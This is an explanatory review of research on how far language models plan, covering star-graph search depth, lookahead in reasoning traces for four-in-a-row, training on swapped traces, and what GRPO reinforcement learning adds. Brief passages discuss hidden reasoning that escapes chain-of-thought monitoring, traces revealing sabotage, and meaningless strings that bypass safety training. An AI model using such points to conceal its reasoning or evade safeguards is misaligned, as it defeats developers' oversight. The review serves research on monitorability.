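Writing a rhyme requires a model to anticipate one word, but most planning problems require it to work through a series of steps that depend on one another. Researchers study this with a puzzle called a star graph, in which several branches extend from a central point, each a chain of the same number of points. The model receives a list of the links between points, the central point and a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first point after the center on the path to the target.

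Suppose the centre is 5 and the links, in scrambled order, are 1–8, 5–3, 2–9, 7–1, 6–4, 5–2, 9–0, 5–7 and 3–6. To get from 5 to 8, the first step could be to 2, 3 or 7. The links near the centre don't show which is correct, because each of these points has one link back to 5 and one link onwards. A model that looks only at those links has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. The reliable method is to work back from 8 to 1, then to 7, then to the centre, which shows that the first step is to 7. If the target were 4, the first step would be to 3, even with the same links.

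This makes the star graph a good test of planning in the strict sense. Naming a different target changes the value of a distant state without changing anything near the choice. A model that does better than chance on unfamiliar graphs must be passing that value back to its first step. This planning is simple, since only one endpoint is worth reaching, but it includes the value backup that the rhyme experiments didn't test.

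Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs to measure how far ahead a model can search without writing anything down. They trained each model on graphs whose branches were all the same length and rewarded only the correct final answer. They started at three links, because with two the model can name the point next to the target. They counted a depth as reached if the model clearly beat random guessing for at least one number of branches, so the reported depths may be greater than a model can search reliably.

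| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning trace switched off | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning trace switched off | Worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

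GPT-4o must be many thousands of times larger than the tiny network, but it managed only two more links. The larger models were much better at handling many branches. Qwen 2.5-7B solved three-link graphs with ten branches perfectly, while the small transformer couldn't learn to name a neighbour of the centre. No fine-tuned model could solve a graph with two branches of six links, which has only 13 points, so the size of the graph wasn't what stopped them.

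How the models learned suggests why they stopped where they did. A model first learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. It then either discovered the whole method and reached perfect accuracy, or memorised the training graphs and didn't improve on new ones. Training doesn't reward learning only part of the method, because tracing back three links of a five-link branch doesn't reach a neighbour of the centre. Adding layers or attention heads to the small transformer didn't raise its limit.

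Models that did discover a method could use it on longer problems than they were trained on. The best fine-tuned models, trained on graphs with up to five links, did better than chance on graphs with up to eight. When Xu and colleagues trained models directly on six, seven or eight links, the models never did better than chance. So a model can carry out a longer search than it can learn to do from final answers alone.

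The fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes also suggest that it follows a method. When it failed on longer graphs, 95% of its errors named a point further along the correct branch. A model that traced the route back from the target and stopped too soon would make this error, whereas a model that guessed would usually land on the wrong branch. The small transformer concentrated its attention on the links between the target and the centre whenever it had learned to solve graphs with three or more branches.

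The difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained models to write the route from the target back to the centre before answering. After only 20 training updates, these models could solve graphs with 20 links, the longest in the study. Each written step needs just one lookup in the list of links, so the model no longer has to fit the whole search into one pass. It also no longer has to discover the method, because the training examples show it. The experiment doesn't measure how much each of these advantages contributed.

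Some evidence suggests that the difficulty of finding the method during training matters a lot. After the small transformer had learned to write the steps, Xu and colleagues trained it to write fewer and fewer of them, until it wrote none. It could then solve graphs with two branches of six links perfectly in a single pass. The same network had failed at four links when it had to find the method for itself.

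### Learning from easier problems

Earlier papers reported very different results for transformers on such puzzles. A 2024 paper by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported that ordinary next-token training failed completely on star graphs. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a network with just six layers to search up to 20 steps ahead almost perfectly, also without written steps.

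Saparov and colleagues used a wider range of graphs, in which routes could branch and rejoin, and varied how far ahead the network had to look. In graphs with randomly placed links, looking one or two links ahead is usually enough to find the right first step. A network trained on these graphs did badly on longer searches, even at lengths that occasionally came up in training. The researchers then generated graphs where every search length from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A network trained on 883 million of these examples learned to search nearly all of them correctly. When training included only searches of up to 12 steps, the network could still manage 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

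They also worked out how a network with so few layers could look so far ahead. For every point in the graph, the network keeps a set of other points found so far to be reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for point 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, the layer can add 5 to the set for 1. Starting from single links, each round of merging can double the length of the routes covered, so five rounds can cover 32 links. Tracing back one link at a time would take 32 rounds.

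Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between this result and their own to the mixture of difficulties in training. A network trained on some one-step problems can learn to look up a link. It can then repeat that lookup to solve two-step problems, and learning each length makes the next easier to learn. Xu and colleagues deliberately prevented this progression by training each model on only one length. Their ceiling is therefore a limit on what a network discovers when it gets credit only for a complete solution. A transformer can hold a much deeper search in its weights if it learns shorter searches first.

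The two experiments differ in other ways that may matter. Saparov and colleagues let every position attend to every other, including later ones, whereas language models attend only to earlier text. They also trained their networks only on graph search, with almost unlimited examples. Even so, they found that networks were harder to train on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult.

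It's unclear which kind of training ordinary text resembles. People write about easy and hard versions of many problems, so pretraining probably includes some problems of graded difficulty. But it doesn't include the easy and hard versions in equal numbers, and it contains many shortcuts, both of which hurt Saparov and colleagues' networks. GPT-5.4's seven steps more directly measure what large-scale training has produced, because Xu and colleagues didn't train it on the puzzle. Seven is therefore a lower bound on what it could do with practice.

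These results count against the local search account, but only slightly. Some language models can pass the value of a distant goal back to an immediate choice without writing anything down, which is planning by any reasonable definition. The results show this only over a few steps, in an artificial task where each step repeats the last. Real problems may be easier because they contain hints about which way to go, or harder because each step requires different knowledge. A model that solves a problem with dozens of dependent steps is unlikely to have planned the whole solution in a single pass, unless it learned a special method for such problems in training.

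### Newer models

OpenAI's November 2026 study links better pretraining to stronger unwritten reasoning. Better pretraining results in lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the base model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers have steadily lowered perplexity, so unwritten reasoning improves with the ordinary progress of the field.

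draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and describes the correlation as strong. The post calls on all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task, in human working time, that their models can complete without written reasoning.

This seems to conflict with *The Depth Ceiling*, where GPT-5.4, a much better model than GPT-4o, searched just one link further with instructions only. But the two kinds of test measure different things. A model can only solve a star graph through a chain of dependent steps. On an ordinary task, a model with better pretraining can recall more, recognise more situations and do more work in parallel, so it can solve harder problems with the same number of serial steps. Better unwritten reasoning is therefore weak evidence of deeper latent planning,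 because it could equally come from an amortised policy that has learned to produce good answers without looking ahead.

A change of architecture could add serial steps directly. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that GPT-6 Astra sends its activations through the same layers more than once. AI safety experts worry that such a model could do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping traces interpretable. He also said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) in its introduction to a translated essay by Sebastian Raschka.

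Raschka doubts that looping explains why Astra's traces are shorter, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to go back over, so it writes less. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took this as evidence that Sol had hidden reasoning. Raschka's caution about trace length is sensible, but it doesn't rule out the effect of architecture on unwritten reasoning that OpenAI's own study found.

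The benefit of doubling a network's depth depends on the method the network has learned. If it traces a route back one link at a time, doubling the depth at most doubles the length of the route it can find. If it merges sets of reachable points, as Saparov and colleagues' network did, one extra layer can double that length. So far, the evidence from language models fits the link-by-link method better. Xu and colleagues' models could handle routes a few links longer than those they had trained on, but on longer ones they stopped partway along the correct branch.

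## Whether written lookahead decides the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can look much further ahead than a single forward pass allows. In a game, it might write out several turns of moves and replies. This is planning in the strict sense only if the model's judgement of the later positions affects which move it makes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* and concluded that models write deep lookahead but don't use it to choose their moves.

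### A tournament with readable traces

Chen and colleagues used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty cell. The game is probably rarer in training data than chess, so memorization should help less. Psychologists also already had a model of how people play it.

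Each of 27 models played every other model four times, for a total of 1,404 games. The developers of 13 of these models don't release full traces, so the rest of the study covers the other 14, which wrote 9,696 traces. GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree by listing the first moves the model considered, the replies it considered to each, and so on. A person did the same for 140 traces. The two versions agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and on the whole tree in 75%. When the trees differed, it was typically by a single move.

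The trees were shallow, with the models' average maximum depth ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 moves by either player, and a mean of 1.78. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for people, rising with skill. The comparison is rough because psychologists inferred the human depths from the moves people made, while Chen and colleagues counted only what the models wrote. A model may also look ahead within its layers, so its written depth is a minimum estimate of how far it looks ahead.

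Models that wrote larger trees won more games. This isn't only because stronger models write more, since OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights. Across models, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, and depth didn't improve the prediction once Chen and colleagues controlled for this breadth. This is only weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because there were few models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

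### Four ways to use the same tree

Chen and colleagues then compared four rules for predicting a model's move. All four use the same kind of score for a position, which counts each side's unobstructed pairs, threes and fours and rewards pieces near the centre. They differ in which positions they score and how they combine the scores.

Suppose a model's trace discusses two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. From the model's point of view, the position after A scores 3 and the position after B scores 1. The replies to A lead to scores of −4 and 2, and the replies to B lead to 0 and 2. Another legal move, C, scores 4, but the trace never mentions it.

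The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move, so it predicts C. The myopic rule scores only the moves in the trace, each by the position immediately after it, and predicts A.

The full-tree rule works backward from the values at the ends of the tree. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the model, so A is worth min(−4, 2) = −4 and B is worth min(0, 2) = 0, and the rule predicts B. In a deeper tree, it would take the maximum at each of the model's turns and the minimum at each of the opponent's.

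The discount rule mixes a position's own score with the value backed up from later positions, using a weight γ between 0 and 1. A is worth 3(1 − γ) − 4γ = 3 − 7γ, and B is worth 1 − γ. The two are equal when γ is one third, so the rule predicts A when γ is smaller than that and B when it is larger.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-tree | 3 | 1 | 4 | C |
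| Myopic | 3 | 1 | Left out | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Left out | A |
| Full-tree | −4 | 0 | Left out | B |

Softmax turns these values into probabilities. The myopic rule gives move A a probability of 88% and move B 12%, while the full-tree rule gives A 2% and B 98%. The rule that gives higher probabilities to the model's actual moves, over all its turns, better describes how the model chooses.

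Thirteen models wrote enough usable trees for this test, and the myopic rule predicted the choices of all thirteen better than the full-tree rule did. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic one, so knowing which moves a model wrote about helps predict its choice. A similar comparison in people had favoured tree search.

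The result is less clear-cut with a more flexible score. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 general features, such as the number of lines holding two of one player's pieces and one of the other's. The myopic rule still won for every model, and γ was zero for 10 of the 13. But for the other three, γ was 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B at high effort), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking) and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort). In the example above, a weight of 0.44 would change the choice from A to B.

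The myopic rule also includes some lookahead. Three enemy pieces in a row with a gap beside them are bad only because of what the opponent can do next, so a score that penalises them already reflects the next turn. The models that gave more weight to such threats won more games. The full-tree rule, meanwhile, depends on the trace containing the replies that matter. If a model writes down one weak reply but considers a stronger one without writing it down, the rule will predict its move badly even though the model has looked ahead.

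### Deleting parts of a trace

These comparisons show only which rule fits the models' moves. To find out whether the text affects the move, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to label the paragraphs in three models' traces by which move they discussed and how many moves ahead the reasoning went. They then deleted paragraphs, gave each model its shortened trace and had it answer straight away.

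| What Chen and colleagues did to the trace | Share of moves that changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| Deleted the final statement of the decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also deleted the longest discussion of a move not chosen | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Deleted the final statement and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Then restored paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
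| Then restored deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Deleting the discussion of a move from the traces changed many of the models' choices, so the models were clearly using the written text and not just the board.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the deeper analysis has a negligible effect, but their test doesn't establish this. They restored every paragraph in which the only simulated moves were first moves, which can include the verdict at the end of a discussion. For example, a model might write "they have to block, and then I have two threats", followed in the next paragraph by "so this move is strong". The second paragraph uses the value of a later position to judge the first move, which is value backup in writing. Deleting the lookahead therefore leaves its result in place.

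A better test would delete or change the lookahead before the model writes its verdict, then let it continue. Chen and colleagues didn't do this. Restoring the first-move paragraphs had also lowered the rate of changed moves almost to that of the controls, leaving little for deeper paragraphs to explain. According to their description of the method, those deeper paragraphs mentioned only the opponent's replies, so paragraphs that followed a line through moves by both sides would not have been restored.

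The restored paragraphs also name the chosen move, and the name alone may be enough to make the model choose it again. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) took GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of its moves in 50 chess endgames and had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank all the legal moves. Given the full explanation, Qwen ranked GPT's move first 30 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the style of explanation. When the move was masked in the explanation, Qwen ranked it in the top three only 4 to 12 points more often. Explanations from unrelated puzzles lowered the correct move's ranking in two of the three styles. Irrelevant text can therefore affect a model's ranking too, but much of a relevant explanation's influence can come from the name of the move.

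The evidence for myopia therefore comes mainly from the comparison of rules. This comparison is fairly good evidence that these models don't choose by minimax over the positions they write down, but weaker evidence that their lookahead has no effect.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might give later positions little weight. Attention may be bad at passing values back through a long text, or the model may have learned to respond to obvious threats. It may also have learned to discount its own forecasts because they are unreliable. If a model updates the board correctly 90% of the time for each move it imagines, the board is correct only 66% of the time after four moves and 53% after six. A rational agent with forecasts this unreliable would discount them too. If this is the explanation, γ should be higher in models that track the board more accurately, but they didn't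 test that.

### Evidence from other tasks

Repeated games, in which two players cooperate or defect over many rounds, give some support to the claim that models are myopic. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compares the probability of the best action before and after the model's reasoning. This probability rose from 27–41% to 83–94% against four types of opponent, including one that always cooperates and one that acts at random. But it fell from 71% to 35% against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

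In the usual form of these games, defecting always scores higher in the current round. Tit-for-tat punishes defection in the next round, so later consequences should decide the choice, and reasoning made the choice worse. But the cause may have been the model's mistaken belief about its opponent rather than short-sightedness. In one losing round, the model at first leaned towards the right view of its opponent, then rejected it after further reasoning.

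In mathematics and number puzzles, the benefit of trying very different solutions depends on the task. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, turned the traces of five reasoning models into trees and measured how far apart successive attempts were. In the 24 Game, traces that jumped between very different attempts were more likely to end in a correct answer. Choosing whichever of three QwQ-32B traces had the longest jumps gave 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for a majority vote. On competition mathematics, success depended almost entirely on the share of attempts that were correct, which is close to true by definition.

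Grok 3 Mini explored less than DeepSeek-R1 but got more of its attempts right, and their final accuracy was similar, so a broad search wasn't the only way to do well. Neither task tests value backup the way four-in-a-row does. In the 24 Game, for example, a finished attempt either makes 24 or doesn't, so the model never has to judge an early step by how an opponent might respond.

The timing of the lookahead may also matter. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer at the end of each reasoning step. This probability often jumped to a high level in a single step, well before the trace ended, and stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's lookahead might decide the answer if it comes before the jump, but not if it comes after. The four-in-a-row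 test doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Training on the wrong traces

If a trace is useful because of its meaning, a model trained on traces from other problems should do badly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small transformers to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct route and a trace of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found that route. At each step, A\* explores from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A second training set had the same mazes and routes, but with the traces swapped between problems.

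A model trained on routes alone solved 10.0% of mazes without loops, compared with 79.9% when trained with correct records and 83.3% with swapped records. On a type of maze that can contain loops, the model solved 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with swapped ones. In a smaller experiment, mixing correct and swapped records gave worse results than using either kind alone, which suggests that consistency mattered more than relevance.

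Even the models trained on correct search records didn't reliably write valid ones. On the hardest mazes in one test, only about half of the correct routes came with a valid record. Reinforcement learning then raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its records that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Kambhampati and colleagues draw on these results in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* to argue that traces need not have a meaning people can understand, and that any such meaning may be an accident of training on human text. They propose treating a trace as text that the model has been trained to add to its own prompt. On this view, the added text doesn't have to make sense, and people have already found meaningless strings that bypass models' safety training.

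Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments with human readers. DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the best for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. In another experiment, seeing a trace made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude calls to outside tools from their argument, because another program has to be able to read them.

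On this view, the deletion test in four-in-a-row measures which passages make a move more probable, but it doesn't show that the model evaluated what those passages describe.

### Where meaningless traces stop working

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, limits what the maze results can show. It trained small transformers on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. In one problem, the model must work out how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given rules about manatees and their glands. A program can check every step of the model's working. Again, one set of models learned from correct traces and another from traces that belonged to different problems.

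| Operations needed | Accuracy with correct traces | Accuracy with swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15, on average | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 (longer than any in training) | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 (longer than any in training) | 58.0% | 17.4% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were almost useless on long problems. They did hardly any harm on problems with up to four operations. The limit on serial steps explains this pattern well, because a trace about another problem lacks the intermediate results that a long calculation needs.

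It is less obvious why the maze models didn't fail in the same way. One difference is that a route is a long written answer, so each move can build on the one before. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on routes also wrote them and mostly failed. The irrelevant records may have helped by giving the network more positions to compute in, as strings of dots can.

Here too, a correct answer did not guarantee valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had the right format and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. However, "invalid" covers some fairly harmless errors, such as adding the wrong quantity when it has the same value as the right one. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly shuffled the words in the training traces, accuracy hardly changed, although no trace passed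 the checks. The lightly shuffled traces still contained most of the useful information. Heavier shuffling cut accuracy on problems with 15 operations from 98.8% to 74.9%.

The same experiments weaken an earlier argument for planning. Models trained on these problems usually calculate only the quantities the question needs, and previous researchers took this as a sign that the models work out what is necessary before they start. But models trained on traces with unnecessary steps wrote unnecessary steps too. When Puduppully and colleagues changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the models still did some of the calculations for the original question. A trace with no unnecessary steps can therefore come from patterns learned in training.

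### Replies to the sceptics

Training a model on meaningless traces shows that traces don't have to carry meaning, but not what a model does with the traces it normally writes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. While Qwen3-4B worked through a chain, they replaced its activations at one written step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model uses the step, its final answer should change to a particular name that they could predict.

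In the larger model, replacing the activations at a written step changed the answer accordingly 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were put at a random place. Changing the original fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, so the written steps carried nearly all the influence they could. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% on chains of two lookups to 30% on chains of six. Editing the text of a step changed the larger model's answer 88.2% of the time, more often than changing the activations did, so experiments that only edit text may exaggerate how much a model relies on its steps.

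These lookups show that a model can use what a step states, but they can't show that models plan, because a lookup requires no choice between possible futures. Together with the word problems, they suggest that the meaning of a trace matters most when each step depends on the result of the previous one. In four-in-a-row, a model can often find a reasonable move without following any line of play to its end.

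Other experiments insert text into a trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) began with requests for which three models included a certain item in over 99% of their responses. Hints inserted into the trace lowered that rate by 73 to 92 percentage points. This shows that the text of a trace can affect the output, but Kambhampati and colleagues could accept the result, since added text can change an output without describing how the model reached it.

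*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It treats the tokens a model writes only as stored state for the computation, separate from the meaning an English reader finds in them. A word could then be essential to the computation and still mislead someone who reads it as an explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether the length of a trace reflects the difficulty of the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues found no real relationship between the length of their models' traces and the amount of work A\* needed. Given an open grid with no walls, a model trained on mazes often wrote until it ran out of space. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports a closer relationship in large reasoning models. Carrying a digit in arithmetic lengthens their traces, and the way a problem is presented changes the size of this effect much as it does in people, with a closer match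 in larger models. The two findings are compatible, because a small network's behavior on an unfamiliar kind of maze is weak evidence about how a large model does arithmetic.

Monitoring a model doesn't require a full account of its reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A trace could reveal that a model is considering sabotage even if half the steps in it are invalid. Predicting what the model will do next is harder, because a reader who finds six moves of careful lookahead in a trace still doesn't know whether the model's choice depends on them.

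## What reinforcement learning adds to the model

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training most likely to teach a language model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. It might teach the model to compare possible futures before choosing, or it might only make the model more likely to repeat good choices, which would improve local search without adding lookahead.

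### One training step

Many open reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer *i* is

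*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the problem asks for the price of an £80 coat after a 25% discount and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The right answer is £54. The model writes four traces:

| Trace | What the model writes | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
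|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes 25% off £80 to get £60, then takes 10% off £60 | £54 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Takes 25% off £80 to get £60, then subtracts 10% of £80 | £52 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Adds the discounts to get 35%, then takes 35% off £80 | £52 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Adds the discounts and gets £52, writes "wait", then starts again and does it properly | £54 | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO applies a trace's advantage to every token in it. Trace 4 therefore makes the mistake at its start more probable, and trace 2 makes its correct first step less probable. Trace 1 starts with the same correct step and makes it more probable, so the effects of traces 1 and 2 on that step roughly cancel.

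Over many samples, this crude method picks out useful steps. If the model solves a problem half the time overall, but 60% of the time when it starts with a particular step, that step appears more often in rewarded traces than in unrewarded ones and becomes more probable. This amounts to value backup, because the result at the end changes the probability of the choice at the beginning. But the backup happens during training, and afterwards the model could take the step out of habit, without representing where it leads, as an amortised policy does. Training also rewards writing "wait" and starting again whenever that turns a failing attempt into a successful one, so it can directly strengthen the habits of a local search.

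Rare successes have a larger effect. If only one of the four answers is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With this reward alone, a model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

### The pass@k test

Sceptics say that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. They test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

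Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves 70% of the problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts and there is a way to recognise the right answer.

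Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such a crossover in real models. They tested base or instruction-tuned models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

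With that many attempts, a model could reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems that each model had solved. In a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had produced at least one valid trace for 24 of the 25 such problems. Guessing is less likely to work in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests, and the crossover appeared there too.

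They also found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was already fairly likely to write something similar. They checked this on only two competition problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model, so the result is weak evidence of a general pattern. Training on traces from a stronger model, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts, presumably because the traces contained approaches that the smaller model rarely or never produced.

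The claim that a trained model's reasoning was "already in" the base model is informative only if the base model can produce that reasoning in a realistic number of attempts. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any text. Within a realistic number of attempts, Yue and colleagues' results fit the local search account well, because training seems to have improved the proposal distribution without adding new kinds of move. They found little difference between six training algorithms. With one attempt, every trained model was still more than 40 percentage points below what the base model achieved with 256 attempts.

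### Why the trained model loses problems

Part of the crossover may come from training for too long on problems the model can already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases this explanation on the pass@*k* formula. If a model gets one of eight answers right in training, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and at that rate it would almost never fail 256 times in a row. So further training on that problem can add almost nothing to pass@256. The training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which can make rarer solutions to other problems disappear.

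They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy with one attempt on two harder sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. On AIME 2025, an American competition, GRPO raised accuracy with one attempt from 7.4% to 10.8% and lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so that fall is only two problems, and the larger sets are more convincing evidence of the loss.

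Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. The total still fell because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of the apparent gains could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail it 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Their second experiment doesn't depend on a list of problems the base model failed. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult sets.

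GRPO couldn't have learned from a group of failures, because they all get the same reward. The training instead used a simpler rule that gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group. The model never saw a correct solution to copy. It became less likely to repeat its failed attempts, which left more probability for everything else. This is a sensible way to widen a search, but it isn't evidence of planning.

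Neither a fall in pass@256 nor a rise in the single-attempt score is enough to show whether a model learned something new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that developers should separate three goals that a single reward now combines: keeping rare solutions, making reliable solutions more frequent, and finding new ones. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training mostly sharpens existing skills when tasks are well within the base model's ability, and new behaviour is more likely when tasks are near the limit of that ability.

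### Problems that the base model never solves

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could enable a model to do things its base model cannot. ProRL, a 2025 method from Mingjie Liu and colleagues, continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They point out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

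For their own experiment, Sun and colleagues used Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove the first colour from the tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a new colour to the end. In one family of problems, the solver must build a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The team invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new problems, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

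Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in this family in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every reward was zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. Performance improved at first, then levelled off with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

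Reinforcement learning can take a model from no successes in 128 attempts to near-perfect performance, but it needed partial credit or suitable practice problems to do so. Practice on problems about matching patterns in tapes could replace partial credit, but practice on equally hard problems that treated the colours as binary digits could not. On a harder family of problems, even partial credit produced no complete solutions.

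What the model learned also had clear limits. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving boxes. After training, it solved 60–70% of scenes that combined familiar features in new ways, up from almost none before. But it still solved almost none of the scenes that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly. A general planner that knew the rules should cope better with unfamiliar situations, though writing a simulator may depend more on mathematical insight than on planning.

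### New combinations of known skills

A model might learn to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up functions that transform strings of characters. The model first learned single functions, such as *f* and *g*. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute combinations like *g*(*f*(*x*)), including pairs it had never practised and chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

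Other experiments found similar gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after practising on two-part problems, compared with 40% after practising on ordinary ones. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that practised on chains of exactly three operations improved on both single operations and chains of up to eight.

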